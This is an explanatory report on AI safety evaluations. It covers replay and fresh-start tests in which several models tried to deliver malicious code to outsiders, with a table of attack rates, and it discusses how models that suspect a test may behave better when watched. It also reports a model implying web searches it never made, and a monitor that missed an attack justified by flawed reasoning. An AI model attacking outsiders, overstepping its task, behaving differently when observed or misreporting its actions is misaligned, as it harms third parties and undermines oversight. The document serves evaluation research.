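An agent's answers about its beliefs help to identify its goal only if it acts on those beliefs. Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays could mean that it acted on different beliefs from those it reported, or that it acted on the reported beliefs with little concern for the victim. The difference hardly matters for predicting what it would do to a real maintainer, but it matters a great deal for correcting the model, because better information would help only if it had acted on different beliefs.

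### The same models from a different start

Järviniemi and colleagues ran other models from the same point in the story. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked.

But none of these models had chosen to start the attack. They took over from a summary in which Mythos 5 had already planned it, much as the models in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation took over from a model that had strayed. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether models would start an attack themselves, using 100 invented security challenges that each began with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned task. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the environment.

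| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
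| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never got as far as an attack here, although they often continued one in the replays. Each result is correct for its own starting situation. The table is more relevant to a company that gives these models fresh tasks, while the replays are more relevant to one that lets them take over unfinished work from other models.

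The reasons for stopping matter as much as the rates of completed attacks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 are quite different models, even though both scored 0. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it would presumably attack more often where attacking was easier. It did continue the attack in the replay, where the hardest preparation was already done.

### Two kinds of suspicion

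An agent's suspicions can distort a test's results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues measured these two beliefs separately by reading the models' written reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Its attack rate of 32 per cent may therefore be higher than it would be in a real network, but its instructions excluded these targets from the task whether or not they were real. Before the model's public release, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported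 that it attacked more often than its predecessors.

Anthropic's newer models present the opposite problem. They attacked rarely or never, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it would behave as intended), although it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer models' improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to spot tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which it was.

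A low overall rate of attacks is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose it suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs and never attacks in those. If it attacks in 1 per cent of all runs, it attacks in 10 per cent of the runs in which it suspects nothing. An observer interested in ordinary work should look mainly at those unsuspicious runs. But there may be very few of them, and they may differ in other ways, for instance by offering the least temptation to attack.

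Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. The July incident seems to support this, because Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. Good and bad results therefore deserve different treatment. A model that attacks after saying that everything is fake may also attack when it is wrong about that. But good behaviour from a model that has said it is being tested doesn't show what it does when it thinks it is unobserved.

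### Tests made from real use

Starting from a real situation can make a test more realistic. In the production evaluations it described in 2025, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the model's last reply, and has a new model write another. The setting looks real to the model because most of it is real. The situations also come in roughly the proportions in which users produce them, as Brunswik wanted for experiments on people. With this method, OpenAI found a behaviour that few people designing a test from scratch would have thought to look for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

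Because this approach samples situations at their natural rates, it detects everyday faults well but rare ones poorly. Past conversations also can't include uses that people have yet to invent. The new model always starts from a situation that an older model reached, so if it would have steered the conversation somewhere else ten messages earlier, the test can't reveal what would have happened next. Replaying long tasks is even harder, because the new model may take an action whose result nobody recorded. Someone then has to simulate the result, and the model may notice the simulation. The tests that inserted stop requests into recordings of software work avoided much of this problem by looking mainly at the model's immediate response.

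Another way to find rare behaviour is to search the records of what models have already done. After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access during a security test, and identified three incidents. A set of transcripts it had overlooked contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

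A search like this can find events far too rare to appear in a sample of conversations, but only if the reviewer recognises them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.
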